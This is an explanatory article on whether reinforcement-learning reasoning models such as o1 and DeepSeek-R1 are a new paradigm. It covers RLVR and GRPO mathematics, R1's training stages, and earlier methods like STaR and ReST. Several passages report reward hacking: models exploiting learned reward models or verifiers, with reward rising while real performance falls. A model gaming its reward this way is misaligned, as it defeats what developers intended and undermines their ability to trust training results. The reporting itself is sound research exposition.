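# Are reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning a new paradigm or a continuation of language models?

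## What reasoning models are and what the dispute is about

A reasoning model is a large language model trained further, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write long intermediate text before it gives an answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, and the training procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI released o1, the model that began the trend, in September 2024. By 2026 nearly every leading developer trained its language models this way.

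Some researchers and commentators regard these models as the start of a new paradigm in AI, while others regard them as the same language models with one more round of training. Both camps include admirers and skeptics of language models.

### From next-token prediction to chains of thought

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it the work of people. The probability that the network gives to a whole text is the product of its single predictions:

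$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

To produce new text, the network picks a token, appends it and predicts again. Models that write this way are called autoregressive, and a network with no further training is called a base model.

A base model only continues text, so from about 2022 developers added two further training phases to make it answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, described this sequence in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) as the stable recipe of the period and noted that both added phases used little computation.

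Also in 2022, researchers found that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps first. One group put worked examples into the prompt, and another added only the words "Let's think step by step". The intermediate text is called the model's chain of thought. Breunig (2025), in *What exactly are “reasoning” and “thinking” models?*, explains that it helps because a model treats the tokens it has already written just as it treats the user's, so each step becomes input for the next prediction. For example, a model that has written down a partial sum can use it instead of having to reach the total in one go.

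Prompting had limits, though, because models like the original GPT-4 gained less and less from longer chains of thought, according to an essay by the research organisation Epoch AI. In reasoning training, the developer sets problems whose answers a program can check, lets the model write out a long chain of thought, and rewards the attempts that end in a right answer. Karpathy and others call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

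### From o1 to general practice

*Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement of o1 on 12 September 2024, called it "a new large language model trained with reinforcement learning". Its main evidence was o1's performance on the AIME, a 15-problem exam that serves as a qualifier for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computation for reinforcement learning, and it also rose as the model used more computation on each question. When human raters compared anonymous answers, they preferred the preview version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some natural language tasks.

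On 20 December 2024, OpenAI previewed its next reasoning model, o3, with a result on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. François Chollet, who devised the puzzles, reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 scored 75.7% on a semi-private set of tasks, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o had reached only 5% by 2024. However, OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and Chollet's team had no version without that training for comparison. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also a different version from the one tested.

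OpenAI disclosed little about its method, so outsiders got their first detailed look at a training recipe that worked when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) also describes a related experimental model, R1-Zero, which the team trained by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, without any worked solutions written by people. During training, its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew longer without any instruction to lengthen them.

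After R1, every major developer soon released a reasoning version of its models (Raschka, *The State Of LLMs 2025*, 2025). In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems without outside tools (Willison, *2025*, 2025). Some developers sold hybrids that could answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, and many added a setting for its length. Google's Gemini 4 models of 2026 have such a setting. In one comparison by the programmer Simon Willison, the same model used 5,311 output tokens at the "high" level and 31,477 at the level above it. Reasoning has become a feature of ordinary language models more than a separate class of product, which is one reason the dispute now concerns the whole field.

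### Five things that "new paradigm" can mean

Participants in the debate use "new paradigm" to describe a model's architecture, its training objective, the source of its training data, its use of computation while answering, and its pattern of abilities and failures. Reasoning models are new in some of these respects and old in others.

The best-documented reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1, has the same architecture as the existing base model it was trained from, V3. Training changed only the values of the network's parameters. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the database Redis, stressed on his blog, antirez, in early 2025 that R1 is an ordinary autoregressive network with no explicit symbolic machinery. The evidence on OpenAI's models is thinner. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who are outside analysts, assert in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series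 all share GPT-4o as their base model. Chollet wrote that o3's score proved "architecture is everything". He meant the whole system, including a search process that he supposed ran while o3 worked on a puzzle, and he called his account of that process speculation.

The training objective did change, although the finished model still writes one token at a time. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting the next token in a document, while RLVR rewards it for reaching a right answer, regardless of the words that lead there. RLHF already used reinforcement learning, so what is new is the source of the reward and how long training remains useful. In RLHF, the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, and a language model trained against it for too long learns to exploit its flaws. RLVR uses automatic checks, which are harder to exploit, and Karpathy gives this as the reason developers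 could run it for much longer than RLHF.

During reasoning training, a model learns from text it has written itself, and a check on the answer determines which attempts to reinforce. DeepSeek's researchers considered this an advantage, because a model that copies human solutions can do no better than those solutions. Chollet had supposed that o3 depended on human-written chains of thought with expert labels. A month later, R1-Zero achieved strong results in mathematics without them, although this does not establish how OpenAI trained o3. DeepSeek's training still drew on human text. The base model had been pretrained on it, and for R1 itself DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning to train on.

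Karpathy sees computation while answering as a new control, because a developer or user can get a better answer by letting the model produce a longer chain. Step-by-step prompting already used extra tokens to improve accuracy, but reasoning training changed how much accuracy those tokens add. The o3 result needs careful reading as evidence of this change, because much of the computation went to repeated attempts, which any language model can make. According to ARC Prize, the smaller run used 6 samples and about 335,000 tokens per task, while the larger used 1,024 samples and about 57 million tokens per task and scored roughly 12 percentage points higher. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 on the AIME is better evidence, because o1 made a single attempt at each problem.

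The last sense concerns what the models can and cannot do. Karpathy describes abilities that "spike" near domains where answers can be checked automatically, alongside elementary mistakes elsewhere. Chollet likewise observed that o3 failed some very easy puzzles. This unevenness is compatible with either view. It suggests continuity if the models fail in the same ways as earlier language models, and a break if those failures have moved or disappeared. Testing has to settle which is the case, and the models being tested keep changing.

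Much of the apparent disagreement over the word "paradigm" disappears once these senses are separated. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of a "new paradigm" in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He meant that developers take an ordinary pretrained model and add a second stage of reinforcement learning, which they can then scale up. Sanfilippo describes R1 in nearly the same terms and concludes that it is just a language model. The two men agree on how R1 was made. Epoch AI's essay calls reasoning models "continuous with prior innovations", but it is about how companies divide their computing budgets between developing models and serving customers. Neither Sanfilippo's post nor R1's architecture provides any information about that division.

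### Two questions and four positions

People also confuse two separate questions, whether reasoning models are new in kind and whether the critiques of earlier language models still apply to them. Critics argued, in various forms, that language models retrieve and recombine patterns from their training text, that they therefore break down on unfamiliar problems, and that making them larger would not fix this. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, because a new kind of system could still have these weaknesses, and the critics could have been wrong about language models from the start. Combining the possible answers to the two questions gives four positions.

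| Holder | Are reasoning models new in kind? | Do the earlier critiques still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanfilippo, on antirez | No. They are language models with more training. | No. The critiques were wrong about language models all along. |
| Amodei | Yes. Reinforcement learning is a second stage to scale. | No. Large gains will continue. |
| Chollet, for ARC Prize | Yes. They search for a solution while answering. | In part. The critiques were right about earlier models, and o3 overcomes the main limitation but not all. |
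| Subbarao Kambhampati | No. There is "no extra magic". | Yes. The models still work mostly by a kind of retrieval. |

In Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati, a specialist in AI planning at Arizona State University, objects to explaining the models' results as reasoning. He does not deny that the models produce correct and important results.

Two entries in the table need explanation. Amodei's essay is about chip exports and doesn't directly answer critics of language models. He is in the table because he forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, which he could not have believed if he thought the approach was about to stall. Chollet's answer on the critiques is mixed because he had argued that language models could not adapt to novelty, but he took o3 to be a system that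 could.

### Why the label matters

The label affects how people judge the many critics who predicted that language models would stall. If reasoning models are language models, their gains count against that prediction. If they are something else, the critics may have been right, and the gains came because developers reached the predicted limit and changed their approach. Sanfilippo accuses critics of redefining "language model" after the fact to escape a failed forecast. Chollet argues that no amount of additional computing power would have got GPT-4 to o3's score, so the people who said that larger pretrained models were not enough deserve the credit.

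Which reading is fair depends on what a given critic predicted. R1-Zero does not refute the claim that pretraining on more text would yield diminishing returns, since its gains came from reinforcement learning. But it counts heavily against the claim that a network with this architecture, which writes one token after another, could never do competition mathematics.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on a combined index of many benchmarks has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but April 2024 is five months before o1, so the timing alone cannot establish the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the measures that sped up are mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated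 their efforts. A forecaster who sees reasoning training as general progress in language models has more reason to expect the same acceleration in law or management than one who sees it as a separate method that relies on checkable answers.

Some practitioners find the argument unproductive. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more useful to discuss what the models can do than to explain away their successes. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied in the same essay that people need to know whether a model reached a right answer for the right reason before they can trust its next one, especially where no automatic check exists.

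## How training on checkable answers works

Each training step of RLVR starts with a batch of problems whose answers the developer already knows, such as mathematics competition questions. The model writes several complete solutions to each problem, which differ because it picks tokens at random, in proportion to the probabilities it predicts. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with the known one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in the right solutions slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely. The adjusted model then attempts the next batch.

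DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 32 problems per step, with 16 solutions per problem. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reasoning problems included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. A program compared mathematical answers with a reference answer and ran submitted code on test cases. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. The science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a blind guess would earn the full reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time, and checking only the answer cannot distinguish a correct guess from sound reasoning.

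### The objective and its gradient

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard objective of RLVR, which is the expected reward:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(q,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[R(o,y)\big]$$

Here $q$ is a problem from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is its known answer, and $o$ is a full solution, including the chain of thought. The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model with parameters $\theta$, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. The reward $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so $J$ is the chance that the model solves a randomly drawn problem in one attempt.

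To increase $J$, the training procedure needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest. The check itself gives no such direction, since it only returns 1 or 0. But the parameters affect $J$ through the probability of each solution, and that probability does have a gradient. Writing $J$ as a sum over all possible solutions of probability times reward, and using the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, gives the policy gradient:

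$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(o,y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\Big]$$

There are too many possible solutions to list, so training estimates this quantity by averaging over sampled ones. The sum over $t$ appears because the probability of a solution is the product of its token probabilities, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. As a result, a single verdict at the end affects every token. If a solution contains a mistake, corrects it, and reaches the right answer, training reinforces both the mistake and the correction.

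### Advantages and a worked example

Used as it stands, the formula gives a noisy estimate, and it learns nothing directly from wrong solutions because their reward is zero. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), therefore replaces the reward with an advantage, which measures how a solution did relative to the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

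Suppose the model writes 8 solutions and 2 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

| Right solutions out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
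| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard problem has a large effect on the update, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. When all 8 solutions are wrong, or all 8 are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The formula would divide zero by zero in these cases, so programmers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator.

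The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 attempts will include a right answer only about 15% of the time. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from because it had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning in pretraining.

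GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), mainly by changing where the baseline comes from. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the eventual reward from a partial solution. This is difficult when the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's average score, and the scores come from the answer check. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) describes GRPO less precisely, as a technique in which the model scores its own attempts using estimates.

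DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on a 16-billion-parameter model. With a common default setting, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after tuning. GRPO needs less compute and is easier to run, but this result gives no reason to think that reasoning models depend on it.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

Generating solutions is slow, so developers make several updates from each large batch. DeepSeek's model wrote 8,192 solutions at a time, and the researchers split them into 16 portions and made one update on each. By the last update, the network had already changed since it wrote the solutions. GRPO accounts for this with the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it, and it limits the effect of that ratio by clipping. For each token, it maximizes

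$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Suppose a token had a probability of 10% and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If the token belongs to a correct solution, training stops raising its probability once it passes 12%, and if the solution is wrong, training stops lowering it once it falls below 8%. Clipping thus prevents a few lucky or unlucky samples from changing the model drastically in one batch.

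Developers choose very different limits. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* uses 0.2 on the lower side and 0.28 on the upper, in line with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. For R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before clipping applies and puts no limit on how far it can fall. DeepSeek found that a low limit blocked learning on many tokens, while a high one could make training unstable.

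The second restraint is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference copy, which discourages the model from losing its general command of language as training raises its reward. DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift from the base model without limiting its total. DAPO drops the penalty. Neither method forces the trained model to stay close to the base model, as a strong penalty against a fixed copy of the base model would.

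### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero's base model, V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The researchers used a short prompt to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between set markers. They rewarded correct answers and adherence to this format, with equal weight on each. They used no learned reward model here because a model can learn to exploit one.

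Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million solutions. AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on single attempts, and taking the most common answer among several attempts raised the final score to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while the model mastered the three easiest levels early. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version in Nature, gives the same AIME figures. DeepSeek also released the trained models, so other researchers can test them.

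Measuring from the starting score of 15.6% overstates what reinforcement learning added over conventional fine-tuning, because a raw base model is poor at answering questions of any kind. DeepSeek's V3, which was conventionally fine-tuned from the same base model, scored 39.2% on the same exam. The model trained by reinforcement learning still scored almost 39 percentage points higher than V3.

Test problems may also have leaked into V3-Base's training data, since the 2024 AIME took place before the data's July 2024 cutoff. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that shared word sequences with test questions or solutions, but it acknowledges that this filter cannot catch paraphrases. Leaks in pretraining could have raised the score both before and after reinforcement learning, so they would not by themselves explain the gain. The problems used for reinforcement learning came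 from competitions held before 2023.

R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, probably because solutions with more working and checking were right more often, so training reinforced them. The researchers' cap on solution length also played a part, though DeepSeek attributes the growth entirely to the model's own adaptation. The cap was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, when the researchers doubled it, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

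### The stages that R1 added

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and often mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. The model was also weak at following instructions and handling open-ended requests. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, alternating supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table gives scores in percent on AIME 2024; IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions; and AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model judges open-ended answers.

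| Stage | Training | AIME | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| 4 (R1) | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

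The readable solutions for the first stage came largely from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept its correct, readable outputs, and people rewrote some of them in a conversational first-person style. Another model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. AIME accuracy fell by almost 19 points at this stage, but reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. In the second stage, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. Tests on a smaller model showed that this reward slightly lowered coding scores, so language mixing had not simply held the model back.

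For the third stage, DeepSeek sampled solutions from the second-stage model, kept the correct ones and added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks. According to its list of settings, DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base again, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, describes the stage as continuing from the second-stage model. If DeepSeek's list is right, the final model learned what the second stage had taught only by imitating text. DeepSeek also used the combined 800,000 examples to train several smaller models.

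In the fourth stage, DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests because these had no checkable answers. It used these reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

The finished R1 scored only about two points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, and it did worse on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). Its large gains were in programming contests and everyday requests. R1-Zero, trained only with answer and format checks, therefore already had most of R1's mathematical ability.

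### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's most quoted evidence that reinforcement learning produces new behavior comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. While solving an equation with nested square roots, the model squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree polynomial. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. The researchers describe this as a distinct change in the model's reasoning and a sign that it had developed its own strategies.

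Skeptics object that base models write similar self-correcting text without any reinforcement learning, in which case training made an existing behavior more common rather than creating it. DeepSeek's own account gives this objection some support. V3-Base's pretraining data included many written-out chains of reasoning, and the web data included a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "check" and "but", and found that they became five to seven times as common during training, so they were already present at the start. Some of them are ordinary words in any text, and longer solutions would contain more of them anyway.

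The suddenness is also open to question. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000, around when the researchers doubled the length cap. The higher cap cannot explain the earlier uses, but it may have contributed to the spike. The excerpt DeepSeek published of the famous passage ends before the final answer. In it, the model starts over by repeating its original first step, so the excerpt does not show that reconsidering helped.

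There is good evidence that training greatly changes how often self-correction appears, but only weak evidence that it creates a new kind of behavior. A better test would compare how often self-correction turns a wrong solution into a right one before and after training, since a model can write "wait" without fixing anything. DeepSeek's researchers say that R1's vivid, humanlike reasoning style mostly reflects choices they made in preparing the first-stage examples and does not show humanlike intelligence.

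### What changes compared with pretraining

Pretraining increases the sum of $\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ over documents, most of which people wrote. The policy gradient increases the same kind of sum over solutions the model wrote, weighting each solution by its advantage. If developers kept only the correct solutions and gave each a weight of 1, the update would be ordinary next-token training on a filtered set of the model's own text, much as in STaR (2022).

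RLVR differs from pretraining in the text it uses and how it weights that text. The model trains on its own solutions, which change as it improves, whereas a pretraining corpus stays fixed. Negative advantages push the model away from its failed attempts, and standard next-token training has no equivalent. Feedback is also much sparser, because pretraining provides a target at every token, while RLVR provides one verdict for a solution that may run to thousands of tokens.

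The added stage involves much less text than pretraining. Even if every R1-Zero solution had reached the maximum length, the run would have produced about 0.2 trillion tokens, less than 1.5% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base. DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding the cost of the base model. These figures come from an early run, so they are a poor guide to what later developers spend.

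The network keeps the same design and still produces its output one token at a time. The answer check is used only during training, so when a user asks R1 a question, no program checks its steps or its result. DeepSeek tried tree search without success, and R1 uses more computation on a hard problem only by writing a longer chain of thought.

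## Earlier methods that led to o1

OpenAI has not published o1's training procedure. However, nearly every step that DeepSeek described for R1-Zero had appeared in research papers before o1's release, some of them written by OpenAI staff. Most of these papers describe versions of one loop, in which a model makes attempts, a test picks out the better ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

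### Expert iteration in board games

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called this loop expert iteration and applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The "apprentice" was a neural network that chose moves without looking ahead. The "expert" was a tree search, a program that simulated 10,000 continuations from a position, concentrating on the most promising moves.

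In each round, the apprentice network played against itself to produce positions, and the search analyzed them. The researchers then trained the network to predict how the search had divided its simulations among the possible moves. The improved network guided the next search, which made the search stronger too. Training began with only the rules of the game, and the final program won 75.3% of its games against the former champion program MoHex 1.0 when both used 10,000 iterations per move. DeepMind independently developed the same method for its Go program AlphaGo Zero and used about 100,000 times as much computation.

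Researchers who applied the loop to language models mostly replaced the tree search with a check on the final answer. The check is a weaker expert because it can only select from solutions the model has already written, while a search can find moves the network would rarely choose.

### Verifiers for school mathematics

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 grade-school math problems. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human-written solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labeled each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, a verifier, on all of these labeled solutions, right and wrong, to estimate the chance that a solution is right. At test time, the verifier scored 100 new solutions to each problem, and the team took the one with the highest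 score. This improved accuracy about as much as making the fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

The model that wrote the solutions was not trained on these labels. The team wrote that autoregressive models "have no mechanism to correct their own errors", and roughly extrapolated that with fine-tuning alone, a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. R1-Zero is also autoregressive and has about 15,000 times fewer parameters, yet it often writes corrections and solves most problems on the much harder AIME. Better pretraining probably explains part of this improvement.

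Cobbe and colleagues also found an early sign of reward hacking. Accuracy rose as the verifier chose from more solutions, up to about 400, and then began to fall. They suggested that a larger pool is more likely to contain wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained the model that writes the solutions. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a set of problems with known answers and a handful of worked examples. Each round has four steps:

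1. The model sees the worked examples and writes a chain of thought and an answer for every problem.
2. For each problem it gets wrong, the researchers add the right answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again.
3. The researchers keep every chain of thought that ends in the right answer and delete the hints from the prompts.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on this collection and use it for the next round.

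STaR repeatedly fine-tunes a language model on the reasoning it wrote when it reached correct answers. When the model gets a question wrong, a new prompt marks the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes a justification for it. For example, if the model fails a question about where people put their grapes just before checking out, the new prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct. The fine-tuning data leaves out the hint, as if the model had produced the justification unaided. Without hints, the model stops improving once it stops solving new problems, because failed problems add nothing to the training data.

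The base model was GPT-J, an openly available network with 6 billion parameters. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five choices per question.

| Model and training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, prompted for an answer only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-J, prompted for a chain of thought | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0 | 5.8 |
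| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned to answer directly | 73.0 | – |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched a model 30 times larger. On addition of numbers with up to five digits, it reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without reasoning. Hints helped most on addition, where they raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32% after one round. Without hints, the model mostly had to master each length before it could learn the next. On GSM8K, hints added solutions for only 0.5% of the training problems and made little difference.

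The filter also let through bad reasoning, because a blind guess on CommonsenseQA is right 20% of the time. The researchers found chains of thought that reached the right answer by simply asserting that the question implied it.

### Why fine-tuning on successes is a form of reinforcement learning

Zelikman and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that STaR approximates a policy gradient. Take a single problem and let $p$ be the chance that the model solves it. Because the reward $R$ is 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, the wrong ones drop out of the policy gradient:

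$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)\big]=p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)\,\big|\,o\text{ is right}\big]$$

Fine-tuning on correct solutions increases the average of $\log\pi_\theta(o)$ over them. If the current model wrote those solutions, the gradient of that average is the last expectation in the formula. The two methods therefore move the parameters in the same direction, and the factor $p$ changes only the size of the step. With many problems, the directions still agree as long as the researchers keep every correct solution, which means easier problems contribute more.

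The match is exact for only one update, because after that the solutions come from an older version of the model. STaR also departs from the policy gradient by making many updates on the same solutions, using the model's most likely solution instead of a random sample, and restarting from the original model each round. Hinted solutions come from another distribution, since the model was given the answer before writing them.

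Fine-tuning on successes has no penalty for wrong answers, and GRPO does. This difference is smaller than it looks. Probabilities sum to one, so making right solutions more likely already makes wrong ones less likely. Subtracting any constant $b$ from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)\big]=\nabla_\theta J-b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_o\pi_\theta(o)=\nabla_\theta J$$

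The last sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. For a single update on fresh samples, the penalty therefore doesn't change the average direction for each problem. In practice, it helps by making the estimate of that direction less noisy.

### From filtering to online reinforcement learning

In 2023, OpenAI researchers returned to verifiers with a stronger model, a fine-tuned version of the GPT-4 base model (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., *Let's Verify Step by Step*). They sampled its solutions to competition problems and had people label each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and trained a process reward model, a verifier that scores every step. This verifier selected a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems when given up to 1,860 solutions per problem, clearly outperforming a verifier trained only on final answers.

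Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at Google DeepMind also trained on successes in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023). They generated a large set of outputs in advance and reused it for several rounds of training. They worked on machine translation, where outputs get a graded score instead of being marked right or wrong. Each round kept only outputs that scored above a threshold, which rose from one round to the next.

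Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified this into ReST-EM and applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems and kept up to 10 correct ones per problem, which gives hard problems more weight than the policy gradient would. They fine-tuned the base model on these solutions and repeated the process. Accuracy on MATH rose by about 6 percentage points. Training on the model's solutions worked better than training on human ones, even when both sets covered the same problems with one solution each.

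Singh and colleagues also worked out what happens when fine-tuning continues past the first update. Suppose a model writes one right solution 20% of the time, another 10%, and wrong solutions the rest of the time. If fine-tuning fits the filtered data perfectly, the model will write the first solution two thirds of the time and the second the other third. Each round removes the errors but preserves the relative odds of the right solutions.

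Two variants followed in early 2024, both covered in the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). V-STaR also kept the wrong solutions and trained a verifier on both correct and wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 4% to 17% on code and mathematics tests with LLaMA 2 models. Quiet-STaR had the model write a short rationale at each token of ordinary text. Training reinforced rationales that made the following text easier to predict, so the method needed no problems with known answers.

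DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper of February 2024 introduced GRPO but still took its rewards from a learned model. The Allen Institute for AI replaced the learned reward with an automatic check in Tülu 3, a family of open models, and named the method RLVR. Tülu 3 came out in November 2024, two months after o1, so it was not a predecessor of o1.

R1-Zero differed from ReST-EM more in how often it sampled from an updated model than in how many solutions it generated. Three rounds of ReST-EM on MATH produced about 720,000 solutions, roughly a seventh of R1-Zero's total. Those solutions came from only three versions of the model, while R1-Zero's came from about 650, because DeepSeek collected new solutions after every 16 updates. R1-Zero's solutions were also much longer.

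DeepSeek also had about 80,000 problems, which matters because models overfit more easily to small sets. ReST-EM's accuracy on APPS, a set of programming problems, fell in the second round, and Singh and colleagues suspected that the model had overfitted to its 2,342 training problems. Researchers still use filtering. For example, *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to select promising partial solutions, then applies online reinforcement learning to fresh continuations of them.

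### Why the idea took until 2024

The STaR paper, which wrote out the policy gradient, appeared in March 2022, two and a half years before o1. Companies rarely publish failed attempts, so outsiders can't know how many tried the idea in between.

One explanation is that earlier base models were too weak. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2 could not improve even on arithmetic, because the training loop works only if the model already gets some answers right. On GSM8K, even the improved GPT-J solved so few problems that it could train on at most about 29% of them. Singh and colleagues reported larger gains for larger models, but on MATH the larger model gained 6.34 points and the smaller one 5.94, a difference too small to be strong evidence.

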